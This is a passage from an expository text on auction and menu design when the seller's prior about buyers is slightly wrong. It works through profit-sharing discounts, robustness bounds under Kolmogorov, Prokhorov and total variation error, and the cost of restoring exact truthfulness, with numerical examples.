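| 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.55 | 8.1 |
| 8.9 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.55 | 8.1 |
| 8.7 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| 8.4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, trace the problem to buyers who are indifferent between very different offers. If buyers differ only in how much they care about quality, and a firm sells them several grades of one product, a buyer is typically indifferent between her own grade and the next one down, so a small error moves her by one grade. If buyers differ in several ways, a buyer may be indifferent between the most profitable offer and a poor one. The loss then doesn't shrink with the error, and the seller in the example loses 5 even if B is worth 8.999.

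### Sharing the profit

Their remedy has two steps. The seller first finds the best menu as if the model were true, and then gives back a fixed share of the profit on every item. If an item costs *c* to produce and the model's best price is *p*, the new price is

$$\tilde p=p-\tau\,(p-c),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{2K\varepsilon}.$$

The seller's model consists of a few typical buyers, each representing a group of real ones. ε is the furthest any real buyer's type can be from that of the group's typical buyer, and *K* measures how quickly values change with type. *K*ε is therefore the model's largest possible error in a buyer's value for an item, as a share of the largest possible profit. In the example it is 0.1/9, or 1.1 per cent. These constants come from an earlier version, Madarász and Prat's *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010).

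To see why the loss is limited, suppose the typical buyer would choose B at the original prices, but the real buyer chooses A at the discounted ones. Their values for each item differ by at most *K*ε, so the real buyer's preference for B over A is at most 2*K*ε weaker than the typical buyer's. The discount favours B by τ times the difference in profit between the two items. Since the real buyer still chooses A, that amount can't exceed 2*K*ε, so the switch costs the seller at most 2*K*ε/τ. The discount itself costs at most τ. The total is smallest at τ = √(2*K*ε), where it is 2√(2*K*ε).

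The same reasoning also works in reverse. If the seller knew the best menu for the real buyers and discounted it, the model's typical buyers would pay almost as much, so the model's own best menu can't be much worse. Adding the two losses gives a limit on the total of

$$4\sqrt{2K\varepsilon}$$

times the largest possible profit.

This limit is loose for errors of a realistic size. For an error of 1.1 per cent, the formula sets the discount at 15 per cent and allows a loss of up to 60 per cent. In the example, the buyer who values B at 8.9 would still pay 7.66, and a 2 per cent discount would have been enough to keep her. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 per cent for every menu, the model would have to be accurate to within about 0.03 per cent. But the limit goes to zero as the model improves, which is not true of the undiscounted menu.

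The seller needs to know an upper limit on the error but not the true distribution. If that limit fails with probability δ, the possible loss grows by δ. The discount also protects sellers who simplify the set of types on purpose. Finding the best menu for a large set of types can take too much computation, so a seller might treat everyone in a postcode as one typical customer. Grouping customers by larger areas reduces the computation but requires a larger discount.

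Madarász and Prat prove that some form of profit sharing is necessary. For any way of adjusting the prices in the model's best menu that doesn't share profit, there are cases where the loss persists however small the model's error becomes. Their result covers one buyer, or many buyers who don't compete for items. The mechanism is exactly truthful because each buyer picks from a list of prices.

### When the proportions are slightly wrong

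A prior can also be wrong about how common each type is. *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2017) studies this error in auctions with *n* bidders and *m* items. It measures the error by the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap at any price between the predicted and the true probability that a bidder's value for an item is at or below that price. If the prior puts 30 per cent of values at or below 5 and the true share is 31 per cent, the gap at that price is 0.01. The paper assumes that the distance is at most ε for every bidder and item, that a bidder's values for different items are independent, and that no value exceeds *H*.

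The limit *H* is unavoidable. One item may always be worth 1, while another is worth a million 1 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise. The distributions of their values are only 0.01 apart. A price of 1 earns only 1 of the expected 10,000 available from the second item, and a price of a million earns nothing from the first.

Their auctions are simple and exactly truthful. In one of them, each bidder can pay an entry fee for the right to buy any items at the highest rival bid for each. Suppose the highest rival bids are 5 for A and 4 for B. The seller believes that a bidder's total gain at those prices is at least 6 half the time, so it sets the fee at 6. A bidder who values A at 10 and B at 7, and can use both, would gain 5 + 3 = 8 before the fee. She pays the fee, buys both items and ends up with a gain of 2.

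If the prior is slightly wrong, the fee is slightly off the true median. Changing one item's distribution by ε changes the probability that the buyer accepts by at most 2ε, because for fixed values of the other items she accepts exactly when her value for that item is high enough. With two items, each off by ε = 0.01, she accepts between 46 and 54 per cent of the time.

A bidder choosing among 20 items has about a million possible bundles, so it is less obvious that errors stay small. Cai and Daskalakis fix her values for every item but one and raise that last value from zero. As it rises, she switches bundles at most once, to one that contains the item. So for any collection of bundles, the values at which she buys one of them form a single interval, and an error of ε changes the probability of an interval by at most 2ε. Repeating this for each of the m items gives a total error of at most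 2*m*ε, which does not grow with the number of bundles.

This limits the revenue error for auctions that visit the bidders in turn, offering each an entry fee and a price list for the items that remain. The true and predicted revenue of such an auction differ by at most

$$2nm\varepsilon\,(mH+\mathrm{Rev}^*),$$

where Rev\* is the highest revenue any truthful auction could earn. The formula holds for bidders who add up their values, possibly with limits on which items they can use together. With two bidders, two items, values up to 1, ε = 0.01 and Rev\* = 1, the difference is at most 0.24.

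A seller who picks a simple auction using the approximate prior gets a fixed fraction of Rev\*, minus an amount proportional to ε*nmH*. For bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, the paper guarantees Rev\*/266 − 96ε*nmH*, compared with Rev\*/8 for the best simple auction when the prior is correct. With two bidders, two items and values up to 1, the guarantee is above zero only if ε is below about 0.00002. Estimating one item's distribution that accurately would take roughly five billion records. The guarantee is this weak because the proof is so general, and the auctions would normally earn far more.

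### When both the values and the proportions are wrong

Kolmogorov distance is a poor measure of the error in the menu example. In the model, half the buyers value B at 9, but their true value is 8.9. The predicted share of buyers who value B below 8.95 is 50 per cent and the true share is 100 per cent, so the distance is 0.5 even though no buyer's value is off by more than 0.1.

*Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) uses a more forgiving measure, the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if their types can be paired so that the total difference in values within a pair exceeds ε with probability at most ε. Under this measure, the distance in the menu example is 0.1. The paper also allows a bidder's values for different items to depend on one another, and aims for nearly all of Rev\* instead of a fixed fraction.

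With a single item, the seller can prepare for the worst distribution within ε of the model. The seller finds it by lowering every value by ε and moving the top ε of the probability to the bottom. If the item is certainly worth 10 in the model and ε is 0.1, the worst distribution has a value of 9.9 with probability 0.9, and the best price is 9.9. Myerson's auction for the worst distribution is exactly truthful and loses at most an amount proportional to *nH*ε. This method doesn't carry over to several items. Hart and Reny found that higher values can then reduce the best revenue, so there may be no worst distribution to prepare for.

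For several items, Brustle and colleagues begin with errors in probabilities alone. They measure these errors by total variation distance, the largest gap between the predicted and true probability of any event. The seller starts with the best auction for the model. When a bidder reports a type that the model doesn't contain, the seller replaces it with the model type whose outcome the bidder would like best and runs essentially the same auction.

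The rivals' types then follow the model except with probability at most ρ, the sum of the bidders' distances. If a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for its items, no report is worth more than *mH* to her, so the model's error about her rivals changes her expected gain from any report by at most *mH*ρ. A lie can therefore gain her at most 2*mH*ρ. The seller earns at most *nmH*ρ less than the model predicts, and no honest bidder loses by taking part. With two bidders, two items, values up to 1 and a distance of 0.001 for each bidder, ρ is 0.002, and the gain from a lie and the shortfall in revenue are each at most 0.008.

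Shifts in values need another step, because two distributions can be close together and still have no value in common. The seller draws a grid with a random starting point and rounds every value down to the nearest grid line. If the lines are 1 apart, the predicted value of 9 and the true value of 8.9 round to the same line 90 per cent of the time. After rounding, the two distributions differ mostly in the probabilities they assign to the same values, so the earlier method applies. A coarser grid removes more of the error but loses more revenue to rounding. Brustle and colleagues choose the width that balances the two.

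The table compares the guarantees for bidders who add up their values. The revenue losses in the last four rows leave out constant factors.

| Setting | Error measure | Loss compared with the best revenue | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madarász and Prat, one buyer | distance between types | 4√(2*K*ε) of the largest profit | exactly |
| Cai and Daskalakis, independent item values | Kolmogorov, for each item | a fixed fraction, plus *nmH*ε | exactly |
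| Brustle and colleagues, one item | Lévy (Prokhorov's one-item relative) | *nH*ε | exactly |
| Brustle and colleagues, several items | total variation | *n*²*mH*ε + *nmH*√(*n*ε) | approximately |
| Brustle and colleagues, several items | Prokhorov | *n*κ + *n*√(*mH*κ), with κ = *nmH*ε + *m*√(*nH*ε) | to within about κ |

In the last row, the loss eventually falls only with the fourth root of ε, so a prior 10,000 times as accurate reduces the bound on the loss to about a tenth.

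Because these results separate designing the auction from estimating the prior, the prior can come from any source, including market research. If it comes from past values and a bidder's values for different items are independent, the number of records needed grows with 1/ε³, so halving the distance ε takes about eight times as many. If the values can be related in any way, the number grows exponentially with the number of items, even for a single buyer who wants only one of them. Brustle and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by assuming the relations have some structure. In their example, a buyer's values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard all depend on the state she lives in, which the seller may not know. The number of records then grows exponentially only with the number of direct influences on any one value, which is one in this example.

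### From nearly truthful to truthful

When several items are sold to several bidders, the auctions that earn the most revenue often make honest reporting optimal only on average over the rivals' types. If the seller is slightly wrong about how those types are distributed, a bidder may gain a little by lying. Auctions that make honesty optimal whatever the rivals report avoid this problem, but Brustle and colleagues point out that they sometimes earn only a fraction of the maximum revenue.

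A buyer's lie can cost the seller much more than the buyer gains. In the menu example, the buyer was only 0.1 better off taking A instead of B, and the seller lost 5. The revenue guarantees for approximately truthful auctions assume that bidders report honestly even when they could gain a little by lying. This may be reasonable if the gain is very small and bidders would need to know a lot about their rivals to find a profitable lie.

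If a single buyer can gain at most η by lying, the seller can restore exact truthfulness with a percentage discount. The seller publishes every possible outcome and its payment as a menu, multiplies all the payments by 1 − √η, and lets the buyer choose. If she switches from an offer originally priced at *p* to a cheaper one originally priced at *p*′, she gives up an extra discount of √η(*p* − *p*′). At the original prices she would have gained at most η by switching, so the discount she gives up can't be more than η, and *p*′ is at most √η below *p*. The seller therefore loses at most a share √η of revenue plus another √η. If values are at most 1 and η is 0.0001, the loss is at most 1 per cent of revenue plus 0.01.

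With several bidders a menu isn't enough, because two bidders might switch to the same item. The usual conversion makes each bidder compete with invented bidders for one of several sampled types, which then takes her place in the auction. The seller draws the invented bidders from the true distribution, so she can't be told apart from them, and the auction receives the mix of types it was designed for. Brustle and colleagues quote a limit on what exact truthfulness costs, which is

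$$2n\sqrt{mH\eta}$$

for bidders who add up their values. With two bidders, two items, values up to 1 and η = 0.008, the limit is 0.51, about a quarter of the most the two items could ever bring in. Reducing it to 0.05 requires an η of 0.00008.

But a seller whose prior is slightly wrong can't sample from the true distribution. The limit shows that approximate truthfulness doesn't greatly raise the best possible revenue, but it doesn't show how this seller could reach that revenue with an exactly truthful auction. Brustle and colleagues guarantee exact truthfulness for a single bidder and only approximate truthfulness for more than one.

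A Groves mechanism doesn't need the conversion. Its payments keep honesty optimal for any $h_i$, so a wrong prior can lead a bidder to buy nothing but can't make her switch to a less profitable item. In the menu example, the seller charges 9 for either item, and the buyer who values B at 8.9 buys nothing. She would buy B with a discount of 0.5 or of 5 per cent. However, with a 5 per cent discount the Groves mechanism earns only 4.28 per buyer, while the discounted menu earns 6.18. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether the random discounts they use for wrong predictions would also give guarantees that depend on how close the prior is to the truth.
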